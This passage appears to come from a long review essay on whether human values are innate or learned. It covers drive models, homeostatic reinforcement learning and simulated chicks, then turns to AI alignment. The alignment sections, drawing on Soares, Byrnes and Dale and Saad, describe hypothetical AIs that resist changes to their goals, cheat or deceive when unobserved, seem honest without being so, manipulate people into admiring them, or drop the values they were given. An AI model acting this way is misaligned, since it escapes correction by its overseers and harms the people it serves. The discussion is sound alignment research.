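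Carruthers is unsure whether his proposal is nativist. The system he describes is innate, but it works on values of every kind without favouring any. He thinks it would no longer support nativism if it turned out to be a by-product of general intelligence. In that case, more intelligent people should probably show stronger placebo effects, and he knows of no evidence that they do.

### Where the predictions differ

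Byrnes's account contrasts most clearly with a stricter learning theory, which allows simple drives but no innate reaction to another's feelings. Both can explain why a woman is upset when her friend cries, but their predictions differ when the usual signs of a feeling no longer match the feeling.

Suppose the friend always smiles bravely when the kidney stone hurts, and the woman knows it. If smiles supplied the reward that built her friendship shard, the smile should still please her a little, and she should be tempted to leave the subject alone. On Byrnes's account, the smile should distress her because it makes her think of pain. A shard theorist could reply that she has learned to care about happiness because it usually leads to smiles. Telling the two accounts apart would then take a long time. If her friend kept smiling through the pain for years, concern based on smiles should weaken,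 while concern based on the idea of pain should not.

The accounts also differ on why people enjoy an enemy's misfortune. Under conditioned reinforcement, a rival's misfortune becomes pleasant because earlier ones were followed by something good, such as relief from bullying. A child could also learn to enjoy it by imitating others. Byrnes predicts that the pleasure can appear the first time, as soon as the other person counts as an enemy, even if the misfortune brings no advantage. Testing this would require young children, or animals whose whole social history the experimenter knows, because adults may be generalizing from earlier rivals.

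People may acquire norms through their beliefs about what is good or through a desire for approval. Carruthers expects people to begin valuing what they believe to be good, whoever tells them. If Byrnes's approval reward is responsible, they should mainly adopt the values of people whose good opinion they want. To test this, an experimenter could tell teenagers that a certain way of treating animals is right, and attribute this view either to experts they trust but will never meet or to older pupils they admire but consider ignorant. Carruthers's account predicts that the experts will have more influence, while Byrnes's predicts that the older pupils will, even when the teenagers think nobody is watching. The finding that toddlers came to prefer whatever they had chosen blindly slightly supports Carruthers's account, because nobody's approval seems to have depended on their choice.

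Experimenters could also apply Parkinson's method to companionship. They could raise rats that always received a particular food in the presence of a certain companion, then make the food repellent and stop providing it. If the rats had valued the companion only as a means to the food, they should lose interest at once. If the companion had become an acquired incentive, they should keep working for its company for a while, then gradually stop because the companion no longer comes with anything good. If company satisfies an innate need, as it seems to in mice, each meeting is itself rewarding, so the interest should last. A second group that had never eaten near the companion would show how strong that interest is without any association with food.

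## Writing the account as a working model

Predictions like these are easier to make precise once someone has written the account as a computer model. The modeller has to specify which parts are present at birth and which change with experience, and can't quietly adjust them to fit an awkward result. Most such models are based on hydraulics, feedback control, reinforcement learning or active inference.

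### Tanks and thermostats

Lorenz modelled instinct as a tank of water. In the 1950 version that Dhein describes, a tap runs steadily into the tank, and the water stands for the energy behind one instinct. A spring holds the outlet shut. The water pushes against the spring, and so does a weight on a pan, which stands for whatever the animal sees or hears that tends to trigger the instinct. When their combined force overcomes the spring, water jets out, which stands for the animal performing the behaviour.

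All of this apparatus is innate, and the animal learns only how to get into situations that trigger it. The model predicts that the longer an animal has gone without performing the behaviour, the weaker the stimulus needed to trigger it, and that the behaviour will be hard to provoke again just afterwards. Liu and colleagues' mice fit this quite well, since they sought more contact the longer they had been alone. But Lorenz's tank empties only when the animal performs the behaviour, whereas the feel of soft cloth was enough to reduce the mice's need.

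Biologists still draw hydraulic models, though not always of instincts. In 2018 Wolf and colleagues used one to explain how desert ants keep track of the distance back to their nest. Its tanks fill as the ant walks out and drain as it walks home, so the water stands for memory. The same kind of model can evidently represent something innate or something the animal has just learned.

Feedback control works like a thermostat. The body has a set point, such as a normal temperature, and any gap between the set point and the present state triggers a correction. The set point and the correction are innate, and in the simplest versions of the model the animal learns nothing. The model predicts that the animal will start eating when its energy falls below the set point and stop when its energy returns to that level.

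*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment that is hard to explain this way. Animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, when a thermostat would have registered no error. Some theorists explain this by having a prediction shift the set point, but in their models the response to the prediction is a reflex. Keramati and Gutkin expect animals to learn new actions as well, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold.

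Byrnes raises other objections in *Re SMTM*, a reply to bloggers who had proposed feedback control as a general theory of the brain. He agrees that the brain contains feedback loops, but doubts that they look much like thermostats. For example, the neurons behind hunger respond to one hormone from an empty stomach, another from a full gut and a third from body fat, and it is hard to find a set point among these signals. He also doubts that all pleasure comes from correcting an error, since a beautiful view would then be pleasant only because it relieved a shortage of beautiful views.

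Byrnes's most useful example is someone who turns down a drink to avoid needing the toilet later. The bladder is not yet signalling anything, so a loop that controls behaviour directly would have nothing to correct. He concludes that drives contribute to a reward signal instead of choosing actions, and that a learning system that can foresee the full bladder works out what to do.

### Reward as a return to balance

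In a reinforcement learning model, the reward function and the learning rule are innate, and the learner learns to estimate the value of everything else. Behaviour should then drift towards whatever earns the most reward in the long run. The model doesn't restrict what the reward function can contain, so a modeller could include an innate love of stamps. Keramati and Gutkin object that the usual theory is circular, since animals seek reward and reward is defined as whatever animals seek. They avoid this circularity by calculating reward from the state of the body.

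Their model gives each bodily need a set point, and defines *drive* as the distance between the present state and all the set points together. For two needs, such as food and company, the formula is

D = (|food gap|ⁿ + |company gap|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where each gap is the difference between the set point and the present level. Reward is the fall in drive:

reward = D before − D after.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that drive is the ordinary straight-line distance when m and n are both 2. Keramati and Gutkin had bodily quantities such as glucose and temperature in mind, so treating company as one of the needs goes beyond their examples.

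Suppose both set points are 10, and a woman's food level is 4 and her company level is 2. The gaps are 6 and 8, so her drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. The table shows what different events are worth to her.

| Food | Company | What she gains | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 units of company | 10 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 units of food | 10 | 8.54 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 units of food | 6 | 3 | 3.0 |
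| 10 | 10 | 3 units of food | 0 | 3 | −3.0 |

The same helping of food is worth about 1.5 when she is lonely, 3 when she is hungry but has company, and −3 when she needs nothing. An observer might conclude that her values had changed twice, although the set points and the formula stayed the same. Anyone who argues that a value cannot be innate because people's preferences shift from hour to hour has to rule out this kind of structure.

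The predictions depend on the exponents. With only one need and m = n = 2, three units of food are worth 3 to any animal that is at least 3 units short. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the gap, so three units are worth 36 − 9 = 27 to an animal that is 6 short and 9 − 0 = 9 to one that is 3 short. This fits the finding that rats work harder for food when they are hungrier. The hungrier animal should also avoid gambles, because an even chance of 6 units or nothing is worth 36 ÷ 2 = 18 to it, less than the 27 from 3 units for certain.

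Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, if it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, an animal could overeat by 3 units and later return to normal for a total reward of −3 + 3 = 0, so it would have no reason to avoid overeating. If the delay reduces the later reward by a tenth, the total is −3 + 2.7 = −0.3, which is worse than the 0 it would get by staying at the set point.

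The model also predicts behavior that simple feedback control, like a thermostat's, would not produce. Suppose a lever has been delivering 1 gram of food and starts to deliver an eighth of a gram. An animal controlled by simple feedback should switch straight from slow pressing to steady fast pressing. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal first waits as long as it usually would between helpings, because it still expects a large one. It then presses in a short burst before settling into a steady rate.

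Even in this model, the link between the body and the reward is indirect. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach through a tube. Yet when they stopped depended only on the total amount of water they received, not on how it reached them. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain calculates the reward from an estimate based on taste, while satisfaction depends on what the body absorbs. On this account, a sweetener with no calories is rewarding because its taste makes the estimate too high. They leave open whether animals inherit these estimates or learn them, so even a fully specified model of thirst does not settle how much of it is innate.

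Overeating is a greater difficulty. An animal that gets a negative reward for eating past its set point should stop, but many do not when the food is very tasty. Keramati and Gutkin add a constant, T, to the reward for such food, and their simulated animal's stored energy then settles above the set point. The constant reproduces the behaviour, but it is a second innate reward, unrelated to balance. If a modeller can add one wherever it is convenient, the claim that reward is a return to balance explains very little. Byrnes's example of a beautiful view would presumably need a constant too.

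Whether having too much should count as a need is also debatable. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) discusses a version that counts only shortages, in which a well-fed animal has no reason to make itself hungry again. The last line of the table would then show a reward of 0 instead of −3. An experimenter could compare the two versions by testing whether a full animal works to avoid more food or just stops working to get it.

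The model has some support from the brain. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine responses to salt, which vary with the animal's need for salt. But combining drives into a single distance is probably too simple. In the formula, hunger can only make contact with pups less rewarding to a female mouse. It would not lead her to attack them, as hungry females did in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Prescott and Jimenez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Understanding the layered brain architecture for motivation*, argue that the brain settles conflicts between drives partly in local circuits and partly across several layers. That arrangement could more easily allow for such attacks.

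### Fixed expectations

Active inference, the theory Kulveit used in his reply to Turner, replaces rewards with an innate expectation, or prior, about which states the animal will be in. The animal acts to avoid surprising states, where the surprise of a state is −ln p and p is the probability the prior gives that state. The animal learns how the world works and which actions will bring about the states it expects.

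Keramati and Gutkin show that active inference is close to their own model. If the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is drive, then surprise equals drive plus a constant. In the example, company reduces the woman's drive from 10 to 6, which makes her new state e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable under the prior as her old one. Behaviour that reduces drive therefore also reduces surprise, so watching her seek company would not show which model was correct. The models differ mainly in mechanism, because only a homeostatic learner has to calculate a reward.

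The word "expectation" can be misleading here. Someone who has been lonely for years has strong evidence that she will be lonely tomorrow. If the prior changed with evidence as ordinary beliefs do, she would come to expect loneliness and stop looking for company. The modeller has to keep experience from changing this one expectation while letting it change the others. This protection lets the expectation serve the same function as a set point or a reward function in other models. A mechanistic account would have to explain what protects it in the brain.

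Set points raise a similar problem. A body can settle at a steady weight because several processes happen to balance there, even though nothing in it represents the right weight. Keramati and Gutkin observe that one can always rewrite such a system as though it had a set point. A good fit to the formula therefore doesn't show that the brain contains a set point.

### Adding another's needs to one's own

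None of these models yet explains why anyone would be troubled by a friend's kidney stone. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, extended the homeostatic model to find out what would make one animal help another. They simulated two animals and let only one, the possessor, reach food. Each animal's energy was either high or low, and at each step high energy had a one-in-ten chance of becoming low. The possessor could eat the food or pass it to its partner.

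A possessor that cared only about its own energy almost never shared. Letting it observe its partner's energy made no difference. It began to share when the researchers changed its drive to

D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

Low energy added about 3.00 to an animal's drive, and high energy added about 0.05. A possessor with low energy therefore reduced its drive by about 2.94 when it fed itself. Feeding a partner with low energy reduced the possessor's drive by half as much, 1.47. A possessor with this coupling that couldn't see its partner's energy often passed food in case the partner was low. When it could also see its partner's energy, it passed food mainly when the partner was low.

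The partner could do nothing in return, so the possessor had no chance to learn to value the partner. But Yoshida and Man also ran a version in which both animals moved freely and either could have an accident that left it unable to feed itself. The animals could then help each other, and sharing still appeared only with the coupling.

In further simulations, the possessor had to judge its partner's energy from an outward expression. Both animals turned their energy into expressions by the same fixed rule. The possessor knew its own energy, so it could learn to read its own expressions, and it then applied what it had learned to its partner's. This is quite close to Byrnes's proposal that a predictor learns from one's own feelings and then responds to someone else's. It also shows how an account can treat concern as innate and the recognition of need as learned.

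The simulation shows that such a coupling would be enough to produce help, but not that any brain contains one. The researchers set the coupling to 0.5 themselves. Changing it to −0.5 would produce spite, so the model still needs something to determine the sign, as Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting is supposed to do.

### Evolving the rewards

A modeller can let the reward evolve instead of specifying it. David Ackley and Michael Littman did this in 1991 with simulated creatures that had to find plants and avoid predators. Each creature inherited a network that rated how good its situation was and stayed fixed for life, and a second network that chose its actions and learned from those ratings. Populations that could both evolve and learn generally outlasted those that could do only one. Over many generations, some behaviours the creatures at first had to learn, such as approaching plants,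 became inherited.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched many possible reward functions for those that produced the most successful learners. In one of their worlds, only avoiding hunger counted as success, but an agent could not eat while it was thirsty. The best reward function also depended on thirst. Selection can therefore favour an innate concern for something that is only a means to survival, because the learner does not live long enough to discover the connection reliably. It seems plausible that an innate interest in company or approval arose this way. But these worlds were tiny, and the researchers decided in advance what a reward could refer to. None of the agents had to attach an inherited reward to a concept learned later, which is the difficulty Turner raised.

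*Machine Zygote* (2026) borrows a method from animal breeding that could make such work more exact. It crosses each of four artificial parents with each of four others and measures how the offspring behave before they have learned anything. The study examines inherited behaviour, not inherited rewards, but the same design could be used to test what offspring come to value when their parents' reward functions differ.

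### Raising artificial chicks

Other researchers use artificial learners to test claims that something must be innate. If a network with no relevant knowledge acquires an ability from the experience a newborn animal has, the animal could have learned it too.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, began with chicks that had spent their first week alone with a virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. The chicks later recognized the object from 11 new angles. The researchers rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video game engine, took 10,000 pictures from a viewpoint moving around inside it, and trained networks on the unlabelled pictures. Using what the networks had learned, a simple classifier then distinguished the object from another one, seen from new angles, with 68.5 to 82.6 per cent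 accuracy, depending on the learning method. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Before any training, a network with 10 layers scored 60.1 per cent and one with 34 layers scored 76.1 per cent, because their wiring already suited pictures. The best learning method improved the smaller network by 28.8 points and the larger one by only 4.2. Inherited structure and learning could partly replace each other, so we cannot tell from a good final score how much of either an animal used. The comparison with chicks is also slightly unfair, since the classifier received labelled examples of both objects and the chicks did not.

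Recognizing an object is different from wanting to be near it. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) built artificial chicks that could move about, and gave them a reward equal to the share of their view that an object filled. The artificial chicks learned to stay close to the object, as real chicks do. But when it appeared against a new background, none of them reliably recognized it, whereas the real chicks had no trouble.

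The program that calculated the reward in this experiment also used information that a genome doesn't have, namely which parts of the picture belonged to the object. A few crude preferences may be enough to get real chicks started. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes a 2026 model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort in which several weak biases together guide an inexperienced animal. In an invented example, if three independent cues each identify a hen correctly 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time.

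The psychologist Justin Wood, who worked on both chick studies, thinks even the reward may be unnecessary. He reports in *Solving the origins of knowledge*, from the International Congress of Infant Studies, that networks without innate social knowledge developed imprinting, shoaling and a preference for their own group just by learning to reduce their prediction errors. A young fish that swims with its neighbours can predict what it will see next, so it stays with them.

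This is the boldest learning-based explanation of social preferences, but the networks inherit the goal of making the world predictable, so they are less blank than Wood suggests. It is also unclear why that goal would lead a fish to seek company, since a fish facing a bare wall would have even less to predict. Evidence from chicks also counts against the explanation. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) found that chicks raised in a virtual world where objects never hid one another still passed tests of whether they expect hidden objects to go on existing. Only 16 chicks took part, but a learner that merely fits its experience should have failed those tests.

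### Values from text

Language models are a more extreme case, because they learn from human writing and have no body to regulate. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked such models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking more consistently. But in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that models' apparent cultural values could shift with trivial changes in how the questions were presented.

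Even if the rankings are stable, they do not show that people could acquire their values without innate drives. The people who wrote the training text felt hunger and pain and had friends, and their writing reflects their values. A network can learn to reproduce those values without having whatever produced them, much as someone with no sense of taste can copy out a good recipe. Developers also usually train the models further on people's ratings of the models' answers, which adds a reward that reflects human preferences.

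Language models use the words "fairness" and "hypocrisy" competently, so these concepts can be learned from what people say. This counts against the nativist argument that such concepts are too subtle to learn from examples. The models are a poor guide, however, to whether a child who had learned the concept of fairness would then care about it. A more informative experiment would remove every expression of concern for others from the training text and check whether any concern still appeared in the model's output, though it is hard to imagine anyone removing every such expression.

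### What behaviour cannot settle

Fitting one of these models to a person means inferring her values from her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this cannot be done from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly those actions.

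Suppose a woman drives her friend to hospital. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants her friend to feel better, and plans sensibly.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces these actions regardless.
- She gets a reward for doing precisely what she does at each moment, and always takes the immediate reward.
- She wants her friend to suffer, and plans so badly that she always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

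More observation will not help, because each explanation can fit everything she would do in any situation. Several rewards can also fit the behavior of a perfectly rational agent, but that familiar problem is less severe because an observer can largely solve it by watching the agent in enough different environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not work either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, and adding "she values nothing" to a description of that behaviour takes hardly any extra code. A realistic account needs much more, because it has to specify her biases in detail. For instance, people will pay more for goods after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing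 the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot even distinguish someone who wants to help and does from someone who wants to do harm but plans so badly that she helps.

Observers therefore need assumptions about how people plan. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how much ambiguity remains under the usual assumptions, and how far real behaviour can depart from them before the conclusions about reward go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, because they define what counts as roughly rational and cannot be established by observing behaviour.

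Their proof applies to an observer who can see only a person's behavior. A neuroscientist can also study the mechanisms that produce it. If stimulating certain neurons makes a mouse avoid a place and later seek company, that is evidence about the reward itself, separate from the mouse's skill at getting it. The perverse explanation would require a learning system that strengthens whatever comes before punishment, and researchers can check whether the connections between neurons change that way. Studies of newborns and tests that devalue a reward further narrow the possible explanations by separating what an animal initially responds to from what it has learned to pursue.

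This evidence still depends on the assumption that "reward" should refer to the signal that trains behaviour. And because a learned desire can differ from the reward that trained it, finding that signal would not by itself reveal everything the woman cares about.

People still judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Some of these could be innate. But each person also knows from her own experience what pain is like and how she responds to it, and the proof leaves out this source of information. Yoshida and Man's simulated animals used a similar source by learning to read their own expressions first, although the researchers had made sure that the animals' partners worked the same way.

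## Using an account of human values in designing AI

Turner and Pope concluded in 2022 that if people acquire their values by ordinary learning from simple rewards, every child is an example of the process that AI designers are trying to control. They pointed out that humans are the only general intelligences known to care about things in the real world, such as whether a friend is well and not just whether she seems well. Some mechanism in the brain produces this concern, so researchers looking for that mechanism know it exists.

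On their view, love of one's family develops from much cruder rewards and is not itself written into the genome. Designers should therefore put less effort into specifying a reward that matches exactly what they want, and more into finding out how an imperfect reward shapes a learner over time.

Critics objected that no AI will go through the natural selection that made people kind. Defenders of the argument answered that selection produced a learning process, through which each person develops kindness anew. Engineers might copy that process without repeating the evolution that led to it, just as the Wright brothers built an aeroplane without repeating the evolution of birds.

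A harder objection is that healthy people have a reason to support norms that protect the sick, because they may fall ill themselves, but a very powerful AI might never need such protection. Defenders pointed to parents, who are far more powerful than their babies, and to vegans, who care about animals that can't repay them. These examples show that concern for others can persist despite great inequality of power, but they may depend on an innate parental drive, which an AI would not have.

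One defender argues that picking the kindest person out of 1,000 takes only log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits of selection, yet that person is much kinder than average, so engineers who understood the mechanism could perhaps go much further. This extrapolation is optimistic. The tallest person in 1,000 is also much taller than average, but nobody could breed people ten metres tall.

Turner and Pope's inference assumes that human values depend mainly on features that brains share with artificial learners, such as reward and generalization. If kindness also needs a particular circuit in the hypothalamus, the way children develop is a poor guide to how a network without that circuit would develop.

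### Soares on the accidents behind niceness

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that humans became nice through a process that AI training is unlikely to repeat. Our ancestors benefited from cooperating, and selection happened to make them care about one another. A different creature could have benefited as much by working out when cooperation was useful to it. Training puts an AI under different pressures, so Soares sees no reason to expect that it will also come to care about others.

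Soares also doubts that roughly correct values would stay roughly correct. Turner had described how one might train an AI to value diamonds. Soares replied that such an AI might come to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style or being near diamonds, and that it would have to settle the conflicts between these values once it could reflect on them. People face similar conflicts. Someone who could not bear to kill 100,000 people one after another might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb. If they noticed this, they could decide to care more about distant people, or decide that their reluctance to kill at close range was just squeamishness. We can't tell which they would choose from how strong their feelings are now.

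A critic of this kind of pessimism suggested that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who understood the innate human rewards could have predicted that people would go on valuing their children, their own group and revenge. If so, values are fairly predictable once the rewards are known. But the example is little evidence of whether training would give an AI similar rewards.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that alien motives are a serious worry, but argues that an AI, especially one of intermediate ability, can be safe without having long-term goals that we would be happy to see it pursue to the extreme. Soares's objection therefore needs two assumptions. The first is that human kindness depends on details of our ancestry that general learning would not reproduce. The second is that an AI will pursue its values so hard that small errors in them become disastrous.

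### Byrnes on approval and ruthlessness

Byrnes shares the assumption about human values and concludes that designers should try to build the missing drives into AI. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) also uses those drives to explain why people disagree about whether powerful AI will pursue its goals ruthlessly. Many alignment researchers expect that it will, but other people find this hard to believe because hardly anyone they know behaves that way. Byrnes also expects ruthless AI, and thinks most people are different because of approval reward, the innate drive that makes it pleasant to be well thought of.

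He starts with how people feel about their own desires. Wanting to cure cancer mainly leads to working on a cure, so an agent that simply wants cancer cured has a reason to keep wanting it and to resist anyone who tries to change its goals. In people, approval reward also responds to their own thoughts, so a desire can feel admirable or shameful before they act on it. A man can want sweets and wish he didn't. People can also welcome a change in their values if their friends would admire it.

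Byrnes thinks approval also supports long-term plans. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never been rewarded for being a doctor, so something else must motivate her now. He suggests this is usually pride in what she is doing. People are so used to motives of this kind that they distrust plans without them. If someone takes a well-paid job in order to give the money away, strangers tend to assume that the real attraction is the salary and status.

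He thinks institutions also depend on approval. He estimates that about 99 per cent of people take pride in following and enforcing norms, which gives honest police officers and judges a chance of catching the corrupt ones. The same laws would not restrain a population of AIs that were all looking for opportunities to cheat. Such an AI would also lack the ordinary feeling that one should stop "helping" people in a way they dislike.

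The explanation fits these attitudes, but so do others. For example, the student may enjoy imagining herself as a doctor. Carruthers's norm psychology would also lead people to value rules for their own sake. Byrnes's inference depends on the attitudes coming from one particular innate reward, which ordinary learning cannot replace. If the attitudes have several sources, an AI might acquire some of them without approval reward.

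Byrnes argues that rewarding an AI for good behaviour would not be enough. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to come to want to be noticed following them, which would not stop it from breaking them when nobody is looking. He therefore wants a reward that depends partly on what the AI is thinking.

### Building the drives

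*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers which human drives to copy in an AI. Byrnes would keep sympathy reward and approval reward but leave out the versions that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. Sympathy reward alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes, but an AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it.

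Much depends on whether people would stay honest if they had no chance of being caught. Byrnes reports that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he readily disagrees with people in public when he is sure he is right, though they may think less of him. He infers that he cares more about being honest than about being liked, and that pride in being honest could survive in an AI with nothing to fear. This is one person's introspection, and a reader of his 2025 essay reported a less reassuring experience. The reader had replaced the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character of their own choosing, and began to feel proud of selfish acts. An AI might learn to make the same substitution.

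Byrnes distinguishes two ways of becoming proud of something. A man may become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts. Or he may love wine first, then come to admire others who love it and take pride in being like them. Byrnes prefers the second way for AI. An AI that sought one person's approval would probably learn to seem honest, which is easier than being honest. An AI with an innate dislike of confusion might instead come to admire clear thinking and take pride in telling people the truth. He imagines such an AI studying the dangers of more advanced AI and reporting what it finds, however unwelcome. He expects this plan to fail, but likes the alternatives even less.

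Engineers would also have to connect the drives to the AI's learned concepts, which is Turner's problem of inaccessibility again. Unlike the genome, they can search a trained network for its concepts of human emotions and label them. But the labels may not stay accurate. If engineers keep updating the AI's reactions from new labelled examples, it will eventually meet situations, such as new technologies, in which the labels no longer match what the engineers intended. If they stop updating, the AI's understanding will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable and has no solution.

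### Defining human values by their evolution

Even if engineers could give an AI any values, they would still have to choose which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim at humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, and act on the wishes that converged. Nobody knows whether those wishes would converge. According to *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

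That essay instead proposes defining human values biologically, as the evolved adaptations that give people preferences about outcomes, including the moral intuitions that help them live in groups. An AI designed to learn our values would then have a scientific question to investigate. It would have a great deal to do, since much of evolutionary psychology, as the essay concedes, consists of plausible stories that are hard to test.

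The definition gives only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some outcomes but not others. Suppose our shared intuitions put A above B and have no bearing on C. The complete rankings A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B all fit those intuitions, and an AI could follow any of them and still count as aligned. According to the essay, the definition would probably rule clearly against human extinction but not settle how to balance individual freedom against group cohesion, which different societies balance differently.

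Critics doubted that evolved values are safe to copy. One reader pointed out that evolution also gave people ambition, a taste for dominance and loyalty to their own tribe. The author answered that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one's tribe. That is good advice, but it comes from thinking about modern conditions, not from the inherited intuition.

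Another reader thought the proposal would still need Yudkowsky's extrapolation. Humans evolved to love sugar when it was scarce, and an AI would have to know whether to satisfy that love or protect people from diabetes. The essay's answer is that the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, where there is no easy fix. The author agreed that this keeps a smaller version of Yudkowsky's idea.

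Readers also challenged the essay's claim that an aligned AI should have no moral weight because people built it, as beavers build dams, and it did not evolve. One replied that a sentient being's suffering matters however that being came to exist.

The proposal assumes that evolved machinery settles enough of what people value to guide an AI. This is doubtful if much of the machinery exists to acquire values from experience. Approval reward, for instance, could make one child proud of honesty and another proud of ruthlessness. An AI that understood perfectly how approval reward works would still have to find out what people care about. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* includes learned values by defining values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, its estimates of how good things are. The drawback is that an addict's brain may assign a high value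 to a drug the addict wishes not to want.

### Whether evolved values deserve to be the target

*Evolutionary debunking arguments* challenge the justification for our values on the grounds that natural selection shaped them, and it favours what helps organisms reproduce, whether or not that is morally right. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with a woman who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief could still be true by coincidence, but she has lost her justification for it. Some philosophers use the argument only against particular values, such as retribution or favouring our own species. Others use it against morality as a whole, which would leave AI designers with no values they could justify choosing.

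Even if the arguments are mistaken, a capable AI might meet one after training and abandon the values its designers gave it. Dale and Saad doubt that designers could keep such arguments from it, because it could reconstruct them. They add that it might take the concealment as a sign that the arguments were sound. Teaching it to accept only the good ones is also risky. An AI that learned to reject favouritism towards humans because it stems from tribal feeling might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family.

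Dale and Saad would rather have an AI that changes its values too little than one that changes them too much, provided people can correct it later. They suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. To test this, researchers could give each of three copies of a language model a different moral theory and show them all invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and under a unanimity rule one vote against would prevent it. The method suits decisions that can wait, but not tasks like driving on a motorway, where doing nothing may be fatal.

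The debunking argument assumes that natural selection strongly influenced what we value. The argument is weaker if people learn most of what they care about, although learned values can face a similar challenge. Someone who discovers that they value honesty only because their friends admired it may wonder whether they have a good reason to value it. An AI could raise the same doubt about values that its developers chose for it.

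### Training on written values

Developers of language models mostly work without an account of where human values come from. They write down how they want a model to behave, and train it towards answers that people or other models judge to fit the description. Dale and Saad explain the appeal of such feedback with a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 1,000 human judgments. For each judgment, a person chose which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. Recognizing a backflip is much easier than doing one, and recognizing an honest answer may be easier than explaining how people become honest.

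This practice assumes that people can describe what they value, and recognize it when they see it, well enough for a model to learn from them. This assumption is weaker than the others because it is compatible with any account of how people acquired their values. But people often misjudge their own motives, and someone judging a model can reward only what looks honest, so the model may learn only to seem honest. Byrnes has the same worry about an AI that seeks one person's approval. Dale and Saad also doubt that ordinary human feedback would teach a model to respond well to debunking arguments, and think training the model to ask a person before taking any high-stakes action would be better.

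Byrnes thinks language models already behave to some extent as if they had approval reward, because they imitate people who have it. Some researchers find this encouraging, while others expect the resemblance to break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side because he does not expect language models to lead to the kind of AI he worries about, though their recent progress has made that view harder to defend. If they do lead to it, designers need to know whether concern copied from human writing persists when a model also learns from rewards for completing tasks. They could test this by training copies of one model with increasing amounts of such reward and checking whether each copy still tells the truth when a lie would earn more reward and nobody would find out.
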